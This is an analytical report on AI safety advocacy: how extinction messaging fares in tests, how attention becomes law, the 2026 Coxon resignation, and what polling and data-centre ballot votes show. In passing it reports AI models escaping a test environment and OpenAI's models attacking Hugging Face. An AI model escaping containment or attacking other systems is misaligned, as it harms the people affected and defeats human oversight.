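Some critics add that talk of extinction adds to the hype that attracts investment in AI companies. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the alarm. ChatGPT would then be another confounder, and nobody has found a natural experiment that would separate the two explanations.

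### The dispute over the extinction message

The main claim of an extinction message is that advanced AI could kill all or nearly all people. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at the AI campaign group Seismic Foundation, want advocates to stop leading with such messages. They think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They also point to internet searches for "AI regulation", which stayed near zero through three years of expert warnings and then rose in August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots.

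The psychological evidence is weaker than the evidence from the message tests. The claim about death rests on terror management theory, but Many Labs 4, a project that repeated one of the theory's classic experiments in many laboratories, did not reproduce the result. Fear of death also did not stop Americans from watching *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that its audience had grown up with pictures of Hiroshima and memories of bombed cities, but people have no such memories of an AI takeover. If they are right, the extinction message should become stronger as real incidents accumulate, which is roughly what Engagious saw in August.

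Defenders of the extinction message mostly accept that it polls badly, but they argue that campaigning on other concerns wins policies that address those concerns rather than extinction. For example, a town that blocks a data centre over its water use may only send the project to another town. A law that keeps children away from companion chatbots leaves a company free to train whatever model it likes.

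How much this matters depends on the policy. The Engagious script called for government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and an emergency off switch, all of which would help against both present and catastrophic dangers. In the July round, participants supported the proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaign for measures like these doesn't need the extinction message. A campaign for an international halt to the most advanced AI development, which MIRI wants, probably does need it, because worries about jobs or electricity bills would justify only much milder remedies.

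Defenders also say that lawmakers have responded to the direct claim, and ControlAI, a campaign group, has used it to win public support from more than a hundred British parliamentarians. This does not contradict the message tests, because a politician in a private meeting can ask questions for half an hour, while a survey participant only reads a few paragraphs. The same group could reasonably talk about extinction in Parliament and something else on Facebook, provided both messages are true and it would be happy for each audience to hear what it told the other.

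In a 2025 essay, Soares urged people who expect a catastrophe to say so plainly and without embarrassment. He reported that in his experience this worked better than hinting at milder worries. Listeners can often tell when a speaker is holding something back, and they have reason to doubt a claim that the speaker sounds ashamed of. His experience is weaker evidence than a trial, though, and officials who agree to meet the president of MIRI are not typical.

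His principle also doesn't lead everyone to the extinction message. Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5%. A researcher who shares that estimate but says everyone will die is no more candid than one who expects extinction but talks only about jobs.

Many campaigns combine the two. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes an eight-week fellowship for online video makers, part of a drive to convince the public that superintelligent AI could end civilisation. The fellowship required 60% of their output to be about AI's effects on society, such as the automation of work. Engagious recommends starting with jobs and children, then moving on to catastrophe. This order seems sensible, and it is honest as long as the campaign goes on to discuss catastrophe and doesn't pretend that jobs were its main concern.

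### The ethics of testing messages

In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026), Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches and invests in AI, objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever messages will turn people against AI. He says he respects the honesty of people who sincerely fear extinction, though he thinks they are badly wrong. He cites a large British study in which messages about extinction did poorly and messages about the environment did well, and predicts that many people whose real worry is something else will make environmental arguments. He also thinks the public's view of data centres is already much worse than the facts justify.

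According to the technology newsletter Ben's Bites, the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt had earlier criticised AI safety groups for fitting their wording to their audience. One of the groups' tests had found that "dangerous AI" worked better on Republicans and "superintelligent AI" on Democrats.

Ng and Soares disagree about almost everything, but both want advocates to be sincere. They would rather an advocate state an unpopular fear than pretend to share a popular one.

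But testing messages can also help people understand something true. *Messages, frames and messengers* proposes an AI counterpart to Climate Outreach, a British organisation that turns research on audiences into free, neutral guidance for people who explain climate change. Doctors do much the same when they test whether patients understand a leaflet, and this isn't usually considered propaganda. Weiss-Blatt's example seems fairly harmless on its own, since a group that believes AI is both dangerous and potentially superintelligent doesn't mislead anyone by choosing one adjective over the other.

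Message testing can mislead people if it changes which beliefs a group claims to have, rather than just how the group words them. Suppose a group's staff think data centres do modest environmental damage and that advanced AI may kill everyone. If they learn that extinction scores 14 and the environment 100, they can look for a clearer way to explain extinction, or they can start a campaign about water. The water campaign would mislead people about why the group wants its policy, and probably about water as well. A research group has more to lose from this than an ordinary campaign, because people consult it expecting its claims to follow its evidence. It could protect itself by writing down, before testing, which claims it believes and how important it thinks each one is.

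### Duration, rival messages and votes

Most of these tests took their last measurement within minutes of the message. Kalla and Broockman's results suggest that fading is normal. If an effect of 5 points halves every week, about 0.3 points remain after four weeks. Researchers could easily check how much of an effect lasts by questioning the same people again a month later. A signature, by contrast, stays on the petition after the signer has forgotten why they signed, which is another reason to measure signatures.

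Participants also usually heard only one side, but in a public debate the other side replies. In the earlier example, a message worth 100 moved a poorly informed person from 50 to 60. A reply worth 0 then moves them back to 50. Brodeur and colleagues found roughly symmetric effects. Their favourable text improved people's view of AI's environmental effect by 21 points and their critical text worsened it by 29, but nobody read both. Engagious tested an optimistic script, and participants disbelieved many of its claims about health, food and the economy, but an AI company with a large advertising budget would presumably write a more convincing one.

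Messages are even less likely to change votes. Suppose that of every 1,000 people who hear a message, 50 come to support AI regulation, one in ten of those cares enough to let it decide their vote, and the candidates visibly disagree about it in a third of races. The message would then change fewer than two votes. That could matter in a close race, but a trial would need about 1.4 million voters in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

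## How public attention becomes law, and how far AI safety campaigns have got

One message changes few votes, so campaigners usually hope to influence policy through a series of steps. Journalists cover an issue, people come to think it more important, officials feel pressure to act, somebody introduces a bill, a legislature passes it and a regulator enforces it. Political scientists use the word salience for how much an issue is on people's minds compared with other issues. Salience is separate from which side people take, since nearly everyone can oppose something, such as potholes, that few people base their vote on.

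If each of the five steps after coverage succeeds half the time, coverage leads to an enforced law about 3% of the time. Doubling the success rate of any one step would double that figure, which is possible for a step that works 5% of the time but not for one that already works 90% of the time. A campaign that gets plenty of coverage but whose bills keep failing in committee probably doesn't need more coverage.

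### From coverage to salience

During the 1968 presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most. The voters' ranking almost perfectly matched how much news coverage each issue received. But editors may cover whatever their readers already care about, so the match could have arisen without the news influencing voters.

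Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White got around this problem in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas* (2017). They recruited 48 mostly small American news outlets. A few outlets at a time prepared articles on a broad policy area, such as immigration or climate, and the researchers chose at random which of two similar weeks they would publish in. In the weeks with the articles, Americans wrote about 13,000 more Twitter posts on the policy area, a rise of about 9% over the week, or 63% of a normal day's posts on that area.

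A campaigner who gets several small outlets to cover AI in the same week can therefore fairly claim to have started a public discussion. The experiment measured only a single week, so it doesn't show whether the discussion lasts. People who post about politics are also not typical voters.

### Pressure on officials

Protest is the most visible way to turn attention into pressure. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam et al., 2013) measured the effect of the rallies that the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held across the United States on 15 April 2009. Rain kept people away in some places, so the paper compared those places with ones that stayed dry. In the dry places, the local movement grew stronger, more people voted Republican in the 2010 midterm elections, and sitting members of Congress voted more conservatively. Each additional protester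 brought the Republicans well over one additional vote, presumably because people who attended recruited others.

The method assumes that rain affected local politics only by reducing attendance at the rallies. Jonathan Mellon has since collected 194 variables that other researchers have linked to the weather, any of which might be another way rain affected politics. Rain also falls on whole regions at once, so the study has fewer independent comparisons than counties. Unlike AI safety campaigners, the Tea Party had a major party ready to take up its demands.

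Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) studied the radical flank, the part of a movement that is more extreme than the rest, in two experiments with 2,772 people. Participants who read about a group with radical tactics became more supportive of a moderate group in the same movement. Radical demands alone did not have this effect. This is some evidence against a common argument for demanding a total ban on advanced AI, which is that the demand will make ordinary regulation look reasonable.

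Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes how Insulate Britain blocked major roads to demand home insulation. The public disliked this, and the group declared that its direct action had failed. Social Change Lab credits the protests with drawing much more attention to insulation and helping more moderate groups win policy changes. But British gas prices were soaring at the time, which gave ministers a strong reason to care about insulation anyway.

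AI protests have so far been small. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has said that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". In 2025 a handful of activists went on hunger strike. One, Michael Trazzi, spent a week outside Google DeepMind's London office because he thought a one-day protest was too easy to ignore. No trial has tested whether protests like these influence AI companies.

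Phone calls to legislators are less dramatic, but there is better evidence that they work. Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole (2015) randomly chose which Michigan legislators constituents would call in support of an anti-bullying bill. The calls raised a legislator's chance of voting for it by about 12 percentage points. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson (2011) sent randomly chosen New Mexico legislators the results of a poll of their own districts, and those legislators voted more in line with local opinion than legislators who weren't sent the results. Both experiments studied state legislators, who hear from few constituents on most bills. An extra hundred messages would probably be much less noticeable to a member of Congress who receives thousands a week.

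### From public support to policy

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, 2014) compared answers to 1,779 survey questions about proposed federal policies with what the government did in the next four years. Even when 80% of the public favoured a change, it happened only about 43% of the time. The preferences of affluent Americans seemed to matter more. A change happened 18% of the time when 20% of them supported it, and 45% of the time when 80% did. Once Gilens and Page accounted for the preferences of the affluent and of organised interest groups, the average citizen's preferences appeared to have almost no effect.

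Critics object mostly to that last step. Affluent and middle-income people usually want the same things, so it is hard to tell statistically whose support mattered. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals. The affluent got their way on 53% of those and the middle-income group on 47%. Even these figures don't measure influence directly, because most proposals fail and whichever group opposes one will usually appear to have won.

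The public may have more influence than the original result suggests, but neither side of this dispute thinks a large majority in a poll guarantees a law. A poll showing 70% support for AI regulation is much stronger evidence that a politician could safely back it than that one will.

Public attention may help explain the difference. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers usually got the rules they wanted when few voters followed the issue. Politicians had little to gain from learning the details, so they deferred to the managers' expertise, and journalists often did the same. Lobbying lost much of its advantage once the public paid attention, because politicians could then lose votes by deferring to business. Trippenbach and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI and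 expect American policy to favour the technology industry unless many people mobilise.

But AI safety researchers have also practised quiet politics. Transformer credits insiders with helping to obtain President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, Britain's AI Security Institute, and testing and transparency requirements in the European Union's AI Act. President Trump rescinded the order, and the EU moved to delay parts of the Act. Reversing a policy is presumably easier if few voters know it exists. More public attention could protect these policies, but it would also reduce the influence of the experts who helped obtain them.

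### The campaigns of 2023 to 2025

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release. The institute asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, but no leading developer announced a pause.

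Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had not signed the letter, but they signed this statement, which was easier for them to support because it included no action for them to take.

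Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the sentence in her annual address that September. Eight days after the statement's release, the British government announced the summit on AI safety that it later held at Bletchley Park. But the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had already discussed existential risk with the same three company heads the week before the statement came out. The statement's organisers can claim to have given politicians something authoritative to quote, but the summit might well have happened anyway.

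MIRI turned to public communication in 2024, which led to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It came out in September 2025 and reached the *New York Times* bestseller list. In October the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. More than 100,000 people signed, including Prince Harry, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI.

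Trippenbach and colleagues concluded in November 2025 that these campaigns had got coverage and signatures, but that there was little sign that the public was mobilising. They argued that extinction warnings had not produced a sustained movement.

ControlAI took a more direct route, asking constituents to write to their representatives and briefing the representatives itself. According to its *Superintelligent AI*, ControlAI had briefed more than 400 lawmakers in four countries since November 2024, and more than 125 British and 30 Canadian lawmakers supported its campaign. ControlAI credits the British support partly to thousands of messages from constituents, which is plausible given the Michigan experiment, though some of these lawmakers may have agreed with ControlAI before it contacted them. The British supporters also make up less than a tenth of the members of the two houses of Parliament,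 and supporting a statement is much easier for a politician than voting for a law that a large industry opposes. Still, unlike most AI campaigns, ControlAI can claim to have produced public endorsements from lawmakers.

### Broader campaigns in 2026

In 2026 campaigners tried to reach people with no previous interest in AI safety. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. Its supporters include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders, as well as ControlAI and PauseAI. Unions and churches have members in nearly every congressional district, so members of Congress may listen to them more readily than to AI researchers. But the declaration is broad enough for all these groups to support, so it doesn't show which issues each would campaign on. SAG-AFTRA, for example, may care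 most about digital copies of actors.

Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a campaign by online video makers, shows the same breadth. It calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements" and lists creators with more than 300 million subscribers in total, including the engineer Mark Rober. One signed because AI models had escaped a test environment, another to protect the natural environment and a third to fight misinformation. The total counts many people several times and includes people who will never see a video about AI.

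The campaign's sign-up form may matter more than the size of its audience. Signers enter a postcode so that their signature can go to their own representative, and the Center for AI Safety plans to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. A representative may care more about 500 names from their own district than about 300 million subscribers around the world.

MIRI launched an advertising campaign in November, with a video for cinemas and outdoor advertisements in New York. In *rcc's Shortform* on LessWrong, rcc (2026) complained that the video never defines superintelligence or explains why it would threaten anyone, and instead makes viewers feel that extinction would be bad, which they already believed. Another commenter replied that people often respond to emotion before argument, and a third said that the absence of advertisements suggests nobody cares. All three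 could be right about different viewers. MIRI could measure the advertisements' effect by showing them in randomly chosen cities and comparing website visits and letters to Congress from those cities with those from other cities.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The resignation of Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher at Anthropic, got more attention than any of these campaigns. He announced it in a thread on X on 8 September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that both companies were racing to build superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) quotes more of the thread, in which he added that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by 2030 and that many executives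 softened their language in public.

Jan Leike had also resigned from OpenAI, and Mrinank Sharma from Anthropic, with similar warnings. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares their reach with Coxon's. The table also includes a post by Matt Shumer, an AI entrepreneur. *Matt Shumer's viral blog about AI's looming impact on knowledge workers* (Kahn, 2026) criticised the post for flawed assumptions.

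| Author | Date | Subject | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | May 2024 | Neglect of safety at OpenAI | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma | February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Matt Shumer | February 2026 | AI replacing office workers | 55 million in 24 hours |
| Jacob Coxon | September 2026 | Extinction and the race to superintelligence | 90 million in under 24 hours, 169 million by 13 September |

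The figure for Coxon's first day comes from *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, The Bhutanese's reprint of his interview with *Time*. The later figure comes from *I Agree With Jacob*, by the software blogger paddo (2026). A view is one display of a post, so there were fewer viewers than views, and many of them will have scrolled past.

Coxon appears to have briefed people before he posted the thread, as anyone who wants publicity for an announcement might. According to paddo, the *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive interview with him 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and three accounts that write about AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. He then gave more interviews, and CBS, the BBC and the *Guardian* covered the story. Critics pointed out that he had joined Anthropic only in July. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* reports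 that he answered suspicions of a financial motive by saying he had left before any of his Anthropic shares became his to keep.

More unusually, some of his former colleagues then backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also supported the account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for "extreme caution". In its official statement, Anthropic praised its own safeguards, and OpenAI declined to comment to several news outlets.

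On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for American AI companies to slow down together. The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also endorsed a slowdown. But Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, while Amodei wrote that slowing down did not mean halting training.

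Politicians responded within about two days. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting a bill to pause AI development, but paddo notes that he had already begun. These responses are still some way from a vote. The attention probably made it easier for these people to speak, though, and politicians who have spoken publicly may find the subject harder to ignore later.

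According to paddo, the thread spread widely because colleagues backed one man's accusation, which made it closer to a disclosure. Lichtenberg stresses growing anger about the data centres AI depends on, which had made people receptive to bad news about the industry. He also raises the possibility of an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep repeating it. He notes that a cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one.

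Shumer's and Sharma's posts suggest that luck matters too. They appeared on the same platform in the same month, and one got about fifty times as many views as the other. The subjects and authors differed, but the gap also resembles the Music Lab results, in which the same song could do very differently in two worlds. A campaign can help more insiders speak publicly, but it can't count on any of them getting 169 million views.

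Emily Forlini, a journalist at *Fortune*, complained instead that Coxon did not say what people should do about his warning (Forlini, 2026). He had mentioned a ban, but readers can't impose one themselves. In the petition experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, helping people plan their action increased signing more than giving them facts did.

### The polls before and after

SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 survey of 1,770 American adults by the polling company YouGov. In the survey, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 85% of respondents who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

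Fear of AI did not make it a priority for most voters. In a poll by The Argument, an American magazine, from May and June 2026, only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of voters thought AI could cause human extinction but did not put it in their top two.

The best-known poll after the resignation ran from 13 to 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), the polling firm Public First asked 2,064 adults for *Politico* how likely advanced AI was to destroy humanity. 17% called it almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The total was 63%, compared with 53% in YouGov's poll a year earlier.

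The ten-point difference may not be due to Coxon, because the questions were different. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could call that a moderate risk without thinking extinction likely. If we count only those who said "significant" or "almost certain", the later figure is 37%, and concern appears to have fallen.

Support for a pause also depends on how the question is worded. Team Human cites a poll in which 68% backed a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. In the *Politico* poll, which also offered the option of continuing because of AI's benefits, 48% wanted a pause and 31% to continue.

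YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers to the same question in 2023 and 2026. The share of liberals who worried about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, going from 45% to 44%. Campaigns during those years may have contributed to the rise among liberals, but so may many other things.

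Even a poll with identical questions on 7 and 15 September would not have isolated Coxon's effect. Amodei's essay and television interview came before or during *Politico*'s survey. *Second Anthropic Researcher Abruptly Quits* (Becker, 2026) reported another resignation on 12 September. In July, OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, and more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had asked the American government to support tools for slowing development. New details of the attack were still coming out in mid-September. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* likewise attributes its timing to a series of warnings that week.

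The thread may have caused some of those events. If Amodei spoke more candidly because of Coxon, Coxon deserves some credit for whatever Amodei changed. But a long essay published four days after a resignation was probably under way before it. A daily survey of the same people, recording who saw the thread and when, could have separated the thread's first effects from later ones, but such a survey can't be run afterwards.

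AI's salience had been rising since well before September. Blue Rose Research (2026), a polling firm that works with Democrats, asked 8,559 people in January which issues mattered most. AI came 29th out of 39, but it had risen more than any other issue over the past year. In March it was 30th of 40 and still rising fastest, according to the firm's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026). An issue can climb quickly from a low rank more easily than it can climb the last few places to the top.

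*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from ITIF, a think tank that generally opposes strict technology regulation, calls the firm's AI survey a Democratic messaging document because the survey tested which statements about AI raise support for Democrats. This objection is fair for the message tests but weaker for the ranking, since a firm that wanted to exaggerate the importance of AI would be unlikely to publish a ranking that put it 29th.

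Shortly before the November midterm elections, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran. AI may have risen in the ranking after Coxon's thread, but two months of exceptional publicity had not put it at the top.

Voters also didn't clearly favor either party on AI. In mid-September, Rothschild (2026) reported in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* that slightly more voters trusted Republicans than Democrats to handle it. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a significant advantage for Democrats. If politicians can't tell which party would gain from a fight over AI, they have less reason to start one, but also more room to work together.

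The autumn polls are much more consistent on the direction of public opinion. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters, 76% put safety ahead of innovation, as did 73% of Republicans. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports that more than 90% thought it important to set guardrails for AI. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, describes a study in which over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligence. Campaigners can therefore claim public agreement with much of what they want, though most of those who agree have not yet shown that they would vote on it.

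### Bills, laws and enforcement by December 2026

At the start of December, members of Congress had three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast models improve.

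None of these is law. In recent Congresses, only one or two bills in a hundred have become law. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it and start over if they still want it passed. Serious legislative proposals now include measures resembling campaigners' demands, which was not true when the pause letter came out, but campaigners can't yet claim that Congress will pass any of them.

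AI safety campaigns have got further in the states. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut the models down. The Center for AI Safety's campaigning arm and Encode, a youth-led campaign group, were among its official sponsors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill on safety frameworks that Encode also sponsored. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

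These two laws are the strongest evidence that AI safety campaigners can influence legislation. In California, campaigners helped to write the bill and lobbied for it, so their contribution is much easier to trace than the effect of an open letter. Neither law depended on the 2026 surge in attention, which came later. But the version that passed came after the veto and required less of companies.

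Public attention has often moved on by the time a law has to be enforced. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, a small sum for a company that spends billions on computing. In Europe, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software used in hiring, until December 2027 or later. Groups that campaigned for the Act can claim some credit for it, but they will have to keep working to secure the protections it promised.

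### The local votes against data centres

Public anger about AI led to binding decisions fastest in local politics. On 3 November 2026, American voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Lichtenberg reports that local opposition had already blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of the year. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, one from each party, had moved to pause or restrict data centre construction after welcoming it.

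The voters were mainly worried about practical matters such as electricity prices, rather than extinction. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that Lichtenberg cites, 77% of respondents worried about higher electricity rates. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data* describes a poll in which electricity prices were the most common complaint about data centres. Opponents of the projects behind the ballot measures also mentioned water and air pollution. National opinion turned against data centres in February and March, half a year before Coxon resigned.

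The local campaigns also needed far fewer steps to succeed. A planned data centre is in a specific place, its neighbours expect to pay for it, and a town can often stop it without persuading a senator. A campaign against superintelligence has none of these advantages, because the danger is in the future and, if one country stops a company, a competitor in another country may overtake it.

Safety campaigners may still benefit from the votes, which showed politicians that opposing the AI industry can be popular. If enough towns refuse, building the computers for larger models will also become slower and more expensive. But people cast these votes over their electricity bills, so campaigners would be misrepresenting the results if they claimed them as support for a pause.

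## What advocacy does to trust in scientists

Jacob Coxon's warning spread partly because people assumed that he had seen the evidence and believed what he wrote. Any safety researcher's warning depends on a similar assumption, that the researcher would have stayed quiet if the evidence had been reassuring. Many scientists worry that asking for a policy weakens that assumption.

Suppose officials think a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. They believe a researcher would warn them about 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, so a warning raises their estimate to 69%. Now suppose the researcher has campaigned for stricter rules, and officials suspect the researcher would still warn them about 90% of dangerous models but also about half of safe ones. A warning then raises their estimate to only 31%, even if the researcher is as careful as before.

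Messling and colleagues point out that advocacy could reduce scientists' credibility with the public and also make their peers doubt their ability to do objective work. Nearly all the experiments are about the public.

### Honest brokers and issue advocates

Much of the vocabulary for this debate comes from *The Honest Broker*, a 2007 book by the political scientist Roger Pielke. An issue advocate uses scientific evidence to argue for a particular policy. An honest broker tries "to expand (or at least clarify) the scope of choice" (quoted in Adler, 2007, *Devaluing Science*) and leaves the decision to people who can apply their own values. A researcher who finds that models can recognise a safety test could act as an issue advocate by asking regulators to ban the test. As an honest broker, the same researcher would explain the drawbacks of keeping the test, replacing it, adding others or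 delaying releases.

Pielke thinks open advocacy is a respectable role in a democracy. His main complaint, in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, is about the stealth issue advocate, who presents a political preference as if it were simply a scientific conclusion.

Critics doubt that anyone can be as neutral as the honest broker is supposed to be. Somebody has to decide which options to list, and a list that omits a halt to AI development favours AI companies. Garrard et al. (2016) argue in *Beyond advocacy* that the division between brokers and advocates relies on an oversimplified idea of objectivity and ignores the many useful roles in between. 4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* prefers the "thoughtful partisan", an idea from political scientist Charles Lindblom. Thoughtful partisans admit which interests and values guide their work, but try to help solve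 a shared problem instead of narrowing the public's choices.

Another reply is that silence has political effects too. In the example above, officials expect to hear about 90% of dangerous models, so if the researcher says nothing, their estimate falls from 20% to about 3%. A researcher who keeps quiet about a dangerous model to appear impartial misleads the officials. But this is an argument for reporting the danger, which an honest broker would do anyway. The argument for also recommending a policy has to be that officials will otherwise hear recommendations only from people with less knowledge or worse motives. *Actions speak louder than words*, an article on climate activism, argues that scientists must act as well as speak, because their usual activities have not brought change quickly enough.

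### Kotcher's experiment

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University ran what became the most cited test of whether advocacy makes scientists less credible. They published it in 2017. According to IFLScience's *Scientists shouldn't be too scared of the public when discussing climate change*, 1,235 Americans took part. Each read a short biography of an invented Dr Dave Wilson, who was a climate scientist in one version and a television station's chief meteorologist in the other. They then read one Facebook post in which Wilson promoted an interview he had given. The post had six versions, in which Wilson did one of the following:

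- reported that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere had reached 400 parts per million
- discussed the risks and effects of climate change
- discussed the pros and cons of several policies
- called for action without saying which
- called for limits on carbon dioxide from coal-fired power plants
- called for more nuclear power plants

Participants found Wilson about as credible when he wanted limits on coal plants as when he reported a measurement. His credibility fell only when he called for nuclear plants, and Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* describes the loss as slight. Kotcher and colleagues suggest that some participants wrongly thought nuclear power was a major cause of climate change, in which case a climate scientist who recommended it would seem not to know the subject. Others may have disliked nuclear power. Either way, the particular policy seems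 to have affected his credibility more than the act of recommending one.

The experiment is much better evidence against a large loss than against a small one. Only about 200 people saw each post, which gave the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations. It would usually have missed a loss half that size.

Participants also encountered Wilson only once. He had no reputation to lose, and no opponent searched his old posts for mistakes. The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, by a member of the research team, adds that participants never saw the interview and that Wilson was an older white man, who may have had more freedom to advocate than a woman or a nonwhite scientist would.

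Real researchers make many public statements. If each one lowered trust by 0.05 standard deviations and the losses added up, twenty would lower it by a full standard deviation, even though an experiment of this size could not detect the effect of any single statement. But the losses might fade between statements, as the effects of most political messages do. In *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017), Simon Donner, who proposed the scale from science to advocacy, welcomed the results but warned scientists not to treat them as permission to say anything they like.

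### Later experiments

Several of the same researchers tested other topics. In *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017), 2,453 Americans read part of a newspaper article by Dr Wilson. Some versions only gave information about a risk, while others added either a mild or a controversial proposal for a law. The table shows how each proposal changed his credibility on an eight-point scale, compared with the information-only versions.

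| Topic | Mild proposal | Controversial proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | Signs about hand washing: +0.22 | Compulsory flu shots: −0.38 |
| Severe weather | Weather alerts: +0.28 | Limits on coastal building: +0.26 |
| Climate change | Tax rebates for solar panels: +0.29 | Regulation: +0.01 |
| Marijuana | Warning labels: −0.05 | Limits on medicinal use: +0.17 |

Only four of these changes were statistically significant: the loss for compulsory flu shots and the gains for weather alerts, coastal building limits and solar rebates. Compulsory shots would affect everyone, whereas few people own land on the coast. Similarly, an AI researcher who wants companies to report accidents asks little of the public, while one who wants to switch off a chatbot that people use every day asks much more.

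Readers of the flu proposal were also more likely to think that Wilson had political motives, and less likely to think that he wanted to inform or serve the public. People who thought he wanted personal gain found him less credible on all four topics, but those who thought he was trying to persuade them did not find him less credible on any. People may not mind persuasion much if they think the scientist is doing it for their benefit.

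Advocacy even made a scientist more credible in an experiment by van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026), reported in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*. They gave 996 Dutch adults a professor's text about replacing garden tiles with plants. In the advocacy version, the professor told readers to remove their tiles, admitted some uncertainty and mentioned that he had removed his own. Readers of this version rated him higher, particularly for his sensitivity and care for society. However, this may have been because of the personal details rather than the advocacy, and garden tiles are not very controversial. The advocacy version also didn't make more readers feel called to act.

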